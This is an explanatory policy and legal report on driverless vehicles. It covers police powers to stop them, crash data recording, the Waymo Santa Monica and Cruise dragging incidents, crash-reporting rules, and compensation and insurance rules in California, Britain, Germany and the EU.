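A stronger power would let police stop or divert a driverless vehicle remotely, from a patrol car or control room, without asking the company. The best argument for it is that companies are hardest to reach in large emergencies, when police most need the streets clear. Human drivers have no right to make an officer wait while they check with their company. NHTSA notes in its letter that people who impede emergency crews can be fined or jailed.

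A remote stop command would create a serious security risk, though. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, and a command that worked for all of them would depend on logins held in thousands of offices. One stolen login could stop a whole fleet in traffic. California makes companies certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks and "false vehicle control commands", but that does little to prevent an impostor from sending a valid command.

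Even the present system relies on fairly weak checks. An official who telephones Tesla to ask for a geofence gives a name, agency and badge number, along with the coordinates, reason and duration, but badge numbers aren't secret. A criminal could also put flashing lights on an ordinary car. A human driver who doubted the lights might drive on to a busy place and ring the police, whereas a robotaxi will probably pull over unless its remote staff intervene.

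The US Supreme Court held in *Brendlin v. California* (2007) that police who stop a car have seized its passengers as well as its driver. An order to halt every robotaxi in a district could therefore detain hundreds of riders whom nobody suspects of anything. It could also strand someone who is trying to get away from an attacker. The London committee heard no convincing proposals for protecting passengers from assault or coercion. Protecting them is harder when a stranger can keep the car from moving, as activists in San Francisco did in 2023 by placing traffic cones on robotaxis' bonnets.

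Protests are the hardest case because police can have both good and bad reasons for ordering driverless cars away. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several Waymo cars on fire. Waymo's guide says a battery fire can take up to 24 hours to put out and gives off toxic vapours, and suggests that crews consider letting the battery burn while protecting what is around it. Keeping empty cars away from a riot is therefore sensible, but police could use the same directive to make a lawful march harder to reach or leave. California's definition gives some protection, since a march announced weeks ahead is hardly "sudden" or "unexpected". However, the statute sets no maximum duration and doesn't require anyone to publish the directives, so outsiders have little means of spotting misuse.

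The case for direct control is much stronger for an officer standing beside the car than for one in a control room. Someone at the scene can see who is inside and whether the way is clear, and can misuse the power on only one vehicle at a time. Lifts already have a key switch that gives firefighters control without a call to the manufacturer. A similar switch would have suited Austin because it would keep working when the phone lines were jammed, although thieves would target the keys. Commands to many vehicles at once are better sent through the company, which can ring back to check that the request is genuine and can let riders out somewhere safe. Each command should expire unless an official renews it, and the police should publish it afterwards.

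## Recording, reporting and investigating crashes

When an empty driverless car crashes, there is no occupant to tell the police how it happened. The car will have recorded the crash in far more detail than a driver could remember, but the company whose driving is in question holds the recording.

### What a driverless car records

A robotaxi records the street with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software also logs its processing, including how it classified each object, the path it predicted for the object and the commands it sent to the brakes and steering. If the car contacted remote staff, there should be a log of the question, the answer and the time of each.

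Investigators need a record of how the software reached its decisions, because video may show only that a car failed to brake, not why. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its logs showed that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the history of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. To find out whether different software would have braked in time, an investigator would also need the raw sensor data and a way to run the software on it, which in practice requires the company's help.

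In California, the company must certify that each car has a recorder that stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. Under the California DMV regulation, the data must be stored in a read-only format and last for three years. The recorder rule doesn't mention the seconds after the impact or the exchanges with remote staff. Companies presumably keep both for their own engineers, but they largely decide for how long.

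Most new American cars also have an event data recorder, a much simpler device connected to the airbags. It saves a few seconds of speed, braking and seat belt data if an airbag inflates or the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 150 milliseconds. This captures collisions with another car or a wall, but a two-tonne car that hits a child barely slows down from the impact itself, so the device may save nothing.

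An event data recorder isn't designed to show whether a person or the software was driving. That requires a separate log of when the automated driving system was on, when it asked the driver to take over and when somebody did. German law requires cars with such systems to log the time and place of each change of control. To protect drivers' privacy, the holder must delete the log after six months, or after three years if the car was in a crash. California instead sets a minimum retention period, to preserve evidence.

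This log matters most for level 3 cars and driver assistance, where software might hand back control a second before impact. The federal crash reporting order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), therefore treats a system as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and turned left onto 24th Street with nobody on board. The best public account of the collision that followed is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the car and from a school security camera.

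Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. The girl fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A Waymo remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came.

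NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes the girl running out from behind a double-parked SUV, but in the NTSB account the SUV, a Suburban, was waiting in a queue. NHTSA issued the document to open its inquiry on 28 January, the day Waymo filed its written report, and may have had little to go on besides the company's description. The school's camera was valuable as a source independent of Waymo.

Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph before the impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The NTSB hasn't published an impact speed. Waymo also said that, in its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph.

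By a rough calculation, braking about a quarter of a second later would account for the difference between those two speeds. Suppose that both drivers brake at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, and that the girl is standing still at the point of impact. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres. The imaginary human therefore starts braking 2 metres later than the Waymo car, a distance covered in about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. If the human responded a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would be about 12 mph instead of 14 mph, and a tenth of a second later it would be about 16 mph. So the comparison depends heavily on exactly when the girl came into view and on how quickly Waymo assumes people respond.

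The speed before braking matters even more. Waymo's comparison seems to start the human at 17 mph too. On the same assumptions, an attentive driver who was doing 12 mph and took one second to begin braking after the girl appeared would have stopped about a metre and a half short of her. Many careful drivers would have slowed to about that speed beside a queue of parents' cars at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating whether the car used appropriate caution so close to a school, with children about, and that can't be judged from a model that starts when the child appears.

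To check Waymo's claim, an outsider would need the time-stamped video and lidar data, to establish when any part of the girl first became visible. They would also need the car's speed and braking logs, and the model with its assumed response time, so that they could rerun it from lower speeds. Waymo has published research on the model, but not enough to reproduce the 14 mph figure.

The logs would also settle whether the car had been speeding just before the collision, which happened in a 25 mph zone about 40 feet beyond a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably over the lower limit moments earlier. It may have been, but it had just turned a corner and was probably still speeding up. Even gentle acceleration could have taken it from under 15 mph to 17 mph within those 40 feet.

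### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact to the car's side, and the car was designed to pull over after such an impact. It drove towards the kerb at up to about 7 mph, dragging her roughly 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers hired by Cruise later concluded that an alert human driver would have realised they had hit something and would not have driven on.

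The next day, Cruise staff met officials from the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California DMV. Accounts still differ on what the officials saw. The DMV said that Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop, and the California State Assembly paper describes claims that Cruise paused the video before the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had played, or tried to play, the full video, but a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some of the meetings.

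Even if the law firm was right, nobody from Cruise told the officials that the car had dragged the woman, which the firm found more than 100 employees already knew. Cruise had decided to play the video without explaining it, and the connection kept freezing. Cruise also gave journalists an account that blamed the human driver and left out the dragging, and showed some of them a clip that ended when the car first stopped. Its written report to NHTSA left out the dragging too.

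The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly for misrepresenting safety information. Cruise recalled its software in November, and its chief executive resigned that month.

The fines came in 2024 and were fairly small:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, for withholding information
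- $1.5 million to NHTSA, for incomplete crash reports
- $500,000 in a criminal case over the false report, which federal prosecutors agreed to drop after three years if Cruise met their conditions.

That adds up to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits cost far more. Cruise never again carried passengers without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The crash alone might have led to a recall and a few bad months, but the concealment made it much harder for regulators to trust anything else Cruise told them.

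### Evidence in the company's hands

Cruise's account was discredited because a complete video existed and two agencies talked to each other, but investigators can't count on either. After a crash involving an empty car, the company may have the only good recording and the staff who know how to interpret it. An injured person may have to sue to see the recording. Even in the Cruise case, the fullest public account came from a law firm and engineers paid by Cruise.

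A company can mislead without falsifying anything. It can choose where a clip starts and stops, or describe a collision accurately but leave out what the car did next. It can also publish a flattering comparison, as Waymo did after the Santa Monica collision, while keeping private the data needed to test it. Waymo contacted NHTSA on the day of the collision and may well be right about the 14 mph figure, but outsiders currently can't check it.

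One inexpensive safeguard would be for the car to send the regulator a hash of its crash data straight away. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, but it will no longer match if anyone later changes the file. The regulator would still need the power to demand the whole file and staff who could interpret it.

NHTSA turned down proposals along these lines in May 2026. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the agency replied to comments asking for independent verification of crash reports, including one that suggested tamper-evident records. It said that hardware and software standards were outside the scope of a reporting order, and that verification would delay reports and add to companies' costs. The delay is a good reason not to require an audit of every report before the company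 files it, but a weak objection to a fingerprint, which a computer can calculate and send within minutes.

### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA has required crash reports from companies since 2021. Under the current order, a company must report the most serious crashes within five days of hearing about them and many lesser ones by the middle of the following month. These deadlines apply even if the company has only heard an allegation, so it can't wait until it has confirmed what happened. It must also report a crash in which its car touched nothing but may have contributed, for example by making another driver swerve into a wall. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

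Before June 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this limit kept companies' staff on call at weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies contacted the agency straight after a notable crash anyway. The longer limit seems reasonable. Cruise filed under the one-day rule, and its report was inadequate because it left out information.

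Under the current order, the public might not learn of a similar omission. Companies must update certain parts of a report when they learn something new, including the car's movement before the crash but not after it. A dragging would therefore go in the written narrative. Companies can ask to keep only three parts of a report confidential: the narrative, the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain. NHTSA would still see all three.

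California also requires its own reports. From 2014, it made companies with test permits count disengagements, the times when a test driver or the system switched off automated driving for safety. The counts were a poor measure of safety because a company could improve its figure by testing on easy roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. They also excluded commercial services, which account for most of Waymo's driving. The April 2026 rules replaced the counts with three reports. They also require every permit holder to report crashes in the federal format, even if the federal order lapses.

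| Report | What triggers it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, within five days | A death, a trip to hospital, an impact with a pedestrian or cyclist, an inflated airbag or a towed vehicle | Dangerous driving without a crash |
| Federal, monthly | Other crashes with over $1,000 of damage, or with less if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Minor bumps in which another vehicle hit the driverless car |
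| California, immobilisation | A driverless car stuck in a live lane until someone retrieves or drives it | Long stops after which the car drives on |
| California, hard braking | Braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts speed by at least 3 m/s, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Slower streets and commercial services |
| California, system failure | A test driver takes over because a system has malfunctioned | Bad decisions by software that is working as designed |

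The hard-braking report is meant to address a known problem, which is that other drivers often run into the back of driverless cars. But it isn't required on streets with limits below 35 mph, which include most of those in central San Francisco, and according to the California State Assembly paper, it's required only for vehicles with a testing permit. The Waymo car in Santa Monica slowed by about 5 m/s before the impact, probably hard enough to count. It still wouldn't have needed a braking report, because the limit was 25 mph and the car was part of a commercial service.

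The immobilisation reports are more useful. They must record how long the car was stopped, what the company tried before sending someone, and whether the car was on railway tracks or in the way of an emergency crew. They must also record whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once, which would help distinguish a mass failure like the San Francisco blackout from unrelated breakdowns.

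These reports would not necessarily have covered the Austin school bus incident, because the car hit nothing, didn't break down and wasn't stuck. In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, saying they would add too much to companies' workload. It can still learn of such incidents from complaints and the news. This works tolerably when a school bus has a camera, but a cyclist who swerves to avoid a car at night is unlikely to complain to a federal agency. NHTSA also declined to collect mileage, saying the order exists to find defects, not to compare companies. The current order runs until April 2028, and the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

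The order also covers driver assistance systems, but less strictly. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the 2025 version for no longer requiring a report when a car using driver assistance has to be towed, unless the crash was serious in some other way. This leaves less evidence about the systems most drivers use.

### Investigating without blame

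The police, NHTSA and the NTSB all looked into the Santa Monica collision, with different aims. The police wanted to know whether anyone had broken the law. They said early on that the girl had crossed away from a crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. NHTSA is looking for a defect that might justify a recall, and the NTSB wants to establish the cause and recommend ways to prevent similar collisions. A child crossing in the wrong place may reduce the driver's fault in a police investigation, but a safety investigator would still expect the car to be ready for it, because children near schools predictably do this.

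The NTSB can demand evidence but can't punish anyone or order a recall, and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. The idea, largely from aviation, is that people speak more freely about mistakes when the investigator isn't trying to convict them. This approach suits driverless fleets particularly well because their cars share software.

The board also lets organisations with relevant knowledge take part as "parties". In Santa Monica these are Waymo and the city's police. Waymo's engineers can explain logs that the board would otherwise struggle to read, but this again gives the company some influence over how the evidence is presented. The board writes its own analysis and can expel a party. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal crash in California after the company publicly discussed the crash during the inquiry.

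Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly provides for statutory inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised vehicles. Their purpose does not include establishing blame or liability. Britain has not yet authorised any vehicles, so the inspectors would currently have little to investigate.

Safety and criminal investigations conflict when both need the same evidence. A remote agent who made a mistake might tell a safety inspector about it but would be unwise to tell the police. If the police can obtain the inspector's notes, the next agent will say nothing to either. But a company shouldn't be able to keep evidence of a crime from the police by giving it to an inspector first.

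A British court faced this conflict after a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015, killing eleven people. Sussex Police asked the High Court for material held by the air accident investigators. In 2016 the court ordered the release of film from cameras in the cockpit, but not the pilot's statements to the investigators. The same division would work well for driverless cars. The cars record sensor data whether or not anyone cooperates, so sharing the data with the police would not discourage people from speaking to investigators. Driverless cars also record much more data than is available in most crashes, so the police would lose less by not having the interviews.

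### Footage of other people's crimes

The cameras on a driverless car also record other people on the street. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that, in late 2021, detectives investigating the killing of an Uber driver in San Francisco noticed Waymo cars passing around the time of the killing and obtained a warrant for their footage. By 2022, a San Francisco police training document stated that driverless cars record continuously and might provide investigative leads. In 2025, Los Angeles police published Waymo video of a hit-and-run to help find the driver.

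Waymo says that it releases footage only in response to a valid legal request, such as a warrant or court order, and that it resists requests that are too broad. This policy is sensible but mostly voluntary, because an American business can generally give the police video of a public street without a warrant.

A shopkeeper's camera covers one doorway, but several thousand cars with cameras on every side could together show where a person went all day, including to a clinic or a political meeting. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's phone location records, even though any passer-by might have seen the person at any one of those locations. Similar reasoning could apply to a request for every recording of one person across a fleet. A request for all footage from one junction over an evening raises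 a different problem, because nearly everyone recorded will have nothing to do with the crime.

California's privacy rule for driverless cars doesn't help pedestrians much. Companies must either tell passengers what personal information they collect that isn't needed for safe driving, or anonymise that information. Pedestrians get no notice, and street video is needed for driving when the car records it. The video soon stops being necessary, but the rule sets no deadline for deleting it.

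Deleting street footage promptly would best protect pedestrians' privacy, because the police can't obtain deleted footage. Crash investigators would object that an injured cyclist may not come forward for weeks. A company could serve both aims by automatically keeping the data from any contact, hard braking or complaint, and deleting most other street footage within days. It would occasionally lose evidence of unrelated crimes, but the cameras aren't there to collect it.

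## Who pays for injury and damage

An injured person needs a crash recording mainly to show who should pay. When a human driver causes a crash, the victim claims from that driver's insurer, which usually settles without a trial. A driverless car has an insurer too, but the victim cannot point to a driver's mistake. Countries differ a good deal in what the victim has to prove instead.

To compare them, imagine that a driverless taxi with nobody on board turns across a cycle lane and knocks down a cyclist who is riding straight ahead. The taxi's sensors detected the cyclist, but its software wrongly predicted that the bicycle would slow down. The cyclist breaks a wrist and misses six weeks of work. Suppose the medical bills, lost pay, damaged bicycle and pain come to $60,000. (A British or German court would probably award less, since payments for pain are lower there.)

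### Four routes to compensation

Victims ordinarily claim in negligence, where they must prove that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person and so caused the injury. Against a human driver, it is usually enough to show that the driver turned across a cyclist's path. If there was no driver, the victim has to prove that a company was careless, for example that an operator skipped repairs or a developer barely tested its software. An employer also pays for harm caused by its employees' carelessness at work, which would include harm caused by a remote agent's bad answer.

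Under product liability, a manufacturer pays if a defect in its product caused the injury. A badly fitted sensor is a manufacturing defect, and the victim doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Software faults are usually design defects, because every car runs the same code. In many American states, the victim of a design defect must show that the company could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. A cyclist hit by a driverless car, for example, would have to explain how the software should have predicted the bicycle's movement.

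Some countries make a vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it for their own purposes, strictly liable. The keeper pays for harm the vehicle causes even if nobody was careless and nothing was defective. The victim only has to show that the injury is connected to the vehicle's operation.

The last route is for the vehicle's insurer to pay the victim first and then seek repayment from whoever was at fault. That way, the victim doesn't have to work out which of several companies made the mistake.

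On any of these routes, a court can usually reduce the award if the cyclist was partly to blame, for instance by riding at night without lights.

### When proof costs more than the injury

Proving that software has a design defect takes experts. Suppose the cyclist's lawyer hires one expert in driving software and another in crash reconstruction, at $500 an hour each. If each spends 100 hours studying the logs, examining the code under a confidentiality order, rerunning the scene and testifying, their combined fees are $100,000, which is $40,000 more than the claim is worth.

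American claimants generally can't recover most of these costs from the losing side. Their lawyers usually work for a share of the award, often a third, and pay the experts in advance. A lawyer who expects to win half the time would need a claim of at least $200,000 to recover the experts' fees on average. That would leave nothing for the lawyer or the client, so few lawyers would take the cyclist's case.

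The cyclist may still get a reasonable offer, because a trial would be expensive for the company too, and it would rather not have outsiders reading its code. But if both sides know that the cyclist can't afford to prove a defect, the offer will probably be lower. Each claim would cost less if the same fault had injured many people, because later claimants could use the first one's evidence. That gives the company a good reason to settle the first claim privately.

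### The cyclist in California

In California the cyclist would probably plead both negligence and product liability. Negligence looks easier to prove because the driving was plainly bad. A driver there must move into the cycle lane before turning across it, and breaking a rule meant to protect cyclists creates a presumption of negligence.

Deciding whose negligence caused the harm is difficult. California's Vehicle Code arguably makes the operating company the car's operator, but this doesn't settle who pays damages. In *Nilsson v. General Motors*, a motorcyclist sued over a 2017 collision with a Cruise test car in San Francisco, alleging only negligence. General Motors accepted in its reply that the car had to use reasonable care. The parties settled in 2018, so the court never ruled on whether a car can be negligent or who is liable if it is.

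California's product liability law favors claimants more than many other states' laws do. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The cyclist would still need the logs to show that the prediction software caused the turn. A company that builds its taxis and never sells them could also argue that it supplies a service, not a product. That argument may well fail, since California has applied strict liability to companies that lease out vehicles, but it would add to the cost of the case.

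The cyclist would probably be paid in the end, because the traffic violation is clear and the company can afford it. The case would be much harder if the taxi had broken no rule and had merely been slow to brake.

### Britain: the insurer pays first

Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect, and the vehicle need only have partly caused the accident. The insurer must also compensate an injured occupant who would otherwise have been driving, which ordinary compulsory insurance doesn't do.

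The insurer can then recover its money from anyone who would have been liable to the cyclist. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle producer that is liable under product liability law. The insurer, rather than the cyclist, may therefore have to prove that the software was defective, and it will have a legal department and possibly many similar claims. Bolt Burdon Kemp's *Driverless taxis could be on UK roads by 2026* points out that the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives insurers clearly identifiable companies to claim from. Knowing which company to sue doesn't help the insurer prove that the software was at fault.

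Access to crash data would help more. The Department for Transport is considering making companies share it with insurers where necessary to decide a claim fairly, and keep it for 39 months. That covers the three years a victim has to bring an injury claim, plus three months to retrieve the data.

The 2018 Act covers only vehicles on a government list, and Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) reported in February that the government had never published one. The 2024 Act is meant to replace the list with its own authorisations, but most of the Act won't be in force before the second half of 2027. If the taxi isn't listed or authorised, the cyclist has to prove negligence.

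The Act also applies only if no individual was controlling the vehicle or needed to monitor it. If a remote driver was steering the taxi, the cyclist would have an ordinary claim against that driver and the driver's employer. The department accepts that insurance policies may need to cover interventions by remote drivers.

### Germany: the keeper pays

German law has made vehicle keepers strictly liable since 1909. An injured cyclist would have to show only that a driverless taxi's operation caused the injury, and could claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The keeper can escape liability by proving force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the German parliament's research service, a fault in the vehicle's automation doesn't normally qualify.

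For harm caused by automated driving, German law doubles the usual limit on the keeper's strict liability to €10 million for personal injury. The remote technical supervisor is liable only for carelessness and, unlike a human driver, does not have to disprove fault after a crash.

Germany's system would serve the cyclist best of the four. Its problems start after the insurer has paid the cyclist and tries to recover the money from the manufacturer. The research service found that these claims are often slow and that they often fail because insurers can't prove a specific fault in complex software without good access to its data. The insurer may then raise the keeper's premium, even though the manufacturer wrote the software. This matters less if one company is both keeper and developer, as Waymo is in some American cities, because the cost stays with the company that can fix the fault.

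Nobody has yet tested these rules on a fully driverless taxi service in Germany. In April 2026 no vehicle in the country had a level 4 operating permit.

### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, gives the cyclist another way to claim. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May changed the date from 9 December, which had left products first sold that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that this version covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

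Under the old directive, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive defines it as one, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a business. It also treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so a robotaxi company can be liable even if it keeps its cars instead of selling them. The cyclist can claim for the wrist and the lost pay, and also for the bicycle unless it was used only for work, as some couriers' bicycles are.

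The cyclist still has to prove a defect, the damage and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways. First, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which matters when the evidence is a huge file of sensor logs.

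Second, the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- Proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, perhaps because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

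In the last situation the court can also presume that the defect caused the injury. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

The taxi's turn might not count as an obvious malfunction, because the software did what it was designed to do, but did it badly. The safety requirement is a more promising argument for the cyclist, because German law requires a driverless vehicle to be able to follow traffic rules by itself, and the taxi broke a rule that protects cyclists. The company could answer that one mistake doesn't show that the car lacks this ability. The cyclist could then rely on technical complexity, which seems to apply to a neural network's prediction.

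Earlier rulings suggest that evidence from the rest of the fleet would help the cyclist. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. The argument should be stronger for taxis that run identical software, provided the cyclist can get the records of the other taxis' mistakes.

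The directive may help German insurers more than German cyclists, who already have an easier way to get compensation. An insurer that takes over an injured person's rights can also use the directive, including the disclosure rules and presumptions that German insurers have lacked.

| Law | Who pays the cyclist | What the cyclist must show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The operating company or developer | Careless driving that a company answers for, or a design that caused the injury | Unsettled law and expensive proof |
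| Britain, 2018 Act | The vehicle's insurer | A listed vehicle caused the accident while driving itself | No published list as of February 2026 |
| Germany | The keeper's insurer | The vehicle's operation caused the injury | The insurer may be unable to recover from the manufacturer |
| EU directive | The manufacturer | A defect that caused the injury, with help from presumptions | Newer products only, and disclosure requires a lawsuit |

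### Hacked cars and missed updates

If an attacker had caused the crash by breaking into the taxi's software, California law would require the cyclist to show that the company's security was careless or defective. The company would reply that a criminal caused the injury.

In Britain, who pays may depend on how the attack worked. If the attacker corrupted the software but the software was still driving, the insurer pays as usual. If the attacker steered the taxi directly, an individual was controlling it, and the 2018 Act arguably doesn't apply. The cyclist might then have to turn to the ordinary motor policy or to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates the victims of uninsured drivers. It's odd that the victim's rights depend on the hacker's method, and Parliament could easily fix this.

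A German keeper might plead force majeure, but German law requires driverless vehicles to protect their radio links and to stop safely if they detect an intruder, so a successful attack would look more like a failure of required equipment. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer owes no less when a third party helped to cause the damage. The cyclist would still need to show that the product was defective, and weak cybersecurity counts towards that.

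Missed software updates can also affect who pays. Under Britain's 2018 Act, a policy may exclude injuries to an insured person who failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay the cyclist, though it may be able to recover the money from the insured person. The rule makes sense for private owners, but a robotaxi company normally installs updates itself, so it can't blame anyone else for a missed one.

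The directive makes a manufacturer liable for defects that arise after sale if they come from software it controls or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, but a recall can count as evidence. Waymo's school bus recalls would therefore have helped a claimant if the directive had applied.

### How much insurance, and whose

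A right to compensation is worth little if the company responsible can't pay. California requires companies with driverless permits to show that they can pay judgments of $5 million, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. An ordinary driver there needs only $30,000 of insurance for each person injured. A cyclist owed $60,000 could therefore collect the full amount from a robotaxi company, but might collect only half from a driver with minimum insurance.

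The $5 million would cover a smaller share of the claims if the whole fleet failed at once. If a hack or a bad update injured 500 people at $60,000 each, the claims would total $30 million. Waymo's parent company could easily pay that, but a small start-up might not be able to. Insurers usually rely on crashes being mostly independent, so the risk of a fault shared by thousands of cars is hard to price.

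The American minimum insurance for lorries looks too low even for a single crash. A haulage company carrying ordinary freight between states needs $750,000 of cover, an amount that hasn't changed since the 1980s. If a driverless lorry hit a minibus and seriously injured ten people, that cover would come to $75,000 each. Britain requires unlimited cover for personal injury. In Germany, the keeper of a driverless vehicle must also insure its technical supervisor.

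Companies can decide among themselves who finally bears a loss, often through an indemnity, which is one company's promise to cover another's losses. For example, a haulage company that subscribes to Aurora's driving system might agree to cover claims about maintenance, while Aurora covers claims about the software. If a lorry failed to brake, the two companies could spend years arguing over whether worn brakes or the software was to blame.

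This shouldn't delay the victim's compensation, and European law tries to prevent that. Under the directive, a victim can claim the full amount from any of the liable companies, which then divide the cost. Neither the directive nor Britain's 2018 Act lets a company use a contract to reduce what it owes an injured person, apart from the British exceptions for altered or outdated software. The directive does let a carmaker agree by contract not to recover a loss from a small software firm. American law leaves more to contracts. A robotaxi passenger, unlike a cyclist, has usually accepted the company's terms, which may require private arbitration.

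### Three proposals for reform

American scholars have suggested several ways to reduce the cost and uncertainty of claims like the cyclist's. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman argue in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) that the law should recognise a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human one. The manufacturer would pay if a person who drove the same way would be negligent. A jury would only have to decide whether a reasonable driver would have turned across the cyclist, and it could do that from a video, without hearing from software experts.

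The main problem with this approach is that a standard based on human drivers may be too low for a machine. A car with sensors on every side might be able to avoid a child whom no human driver could have seen in time, but the company would owe nothing if the car failed to do so. Widen and Koopman would keep product liability alongside negligence, so a family with a large claim could still argue that the design was defective. This seems a good way to divide claims, because plaintiffs would need expensive proof only when enough money was at stake to justify it.

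Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin go further in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). Their "manufacturer enterprise responsibility" would replace injury lawsuits with a fund financed by manufacturers. Anyone injured by the operation of a highly automated vehicle could claim from the fund without proving fault or a defect. The cyclist would need little more than medical bills and evidence of the collision.

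Manufacturers could fairly object that they would be paying for other people's bad driving, such as when someone runs into the back of a Waymo car. But manufacturers can prevent some of those crashes too, and ignoring fault saves the cost of arguing about it. A more practical drawback is that Abraham and Rabin would start the scheme only when a quarter of registered vehicles are highly automated. In the United States, that means more than 70 million of roughly 290 million vehicles, and Waymo has only a few thousand.

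Mark Geistfeld's *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) proposes judging a vehicle's design by the performance of the whole fleet. The design would count as reasonably safe if adequate testing before sale showed that the fully working system was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. The manufacturer would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, expressed as the cost of insuring the vehicle, and would stay liable for malfunctions, including programming errors and, with some qualifications, hacking. The advantage is that companies would know in advance what standard they had to meet, and courts wouldn't have to decide after each crash how the software should have been designed.

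According to Waymo's own figures, its cars have less than a fifth of the human rate of injury crashes, so the company would probably pass. The cyclist's claim about the design would then fail, even though any careful driver would have avoided the turn. Geistfeld could reply that the cyclist still has a claim if a programming error caused the turn, and that extra liability makes a safer kind of car more expensive. But someone has to examine the software to tell a programming error from an accepted limit of the design, and the cyclist couldn't afford that examination.

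For a claim of this size, Widen and Koopman's proposal would probably do the most good in the short term, because American courts could adopt much of it without new laws. Making the insurer pay first, as Britain intends to, would be even better for the cyclist but would need legislation in each state.

### What Waymo's insurance claims show

How much these rules would cost a company depends on how often its cars hurt people. Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, have studied this using liability claims, which are demands for payment from people who say the insured vehicle was at fault. Claims therefore measure fault better than crash counts do, although some claims are unfounded.

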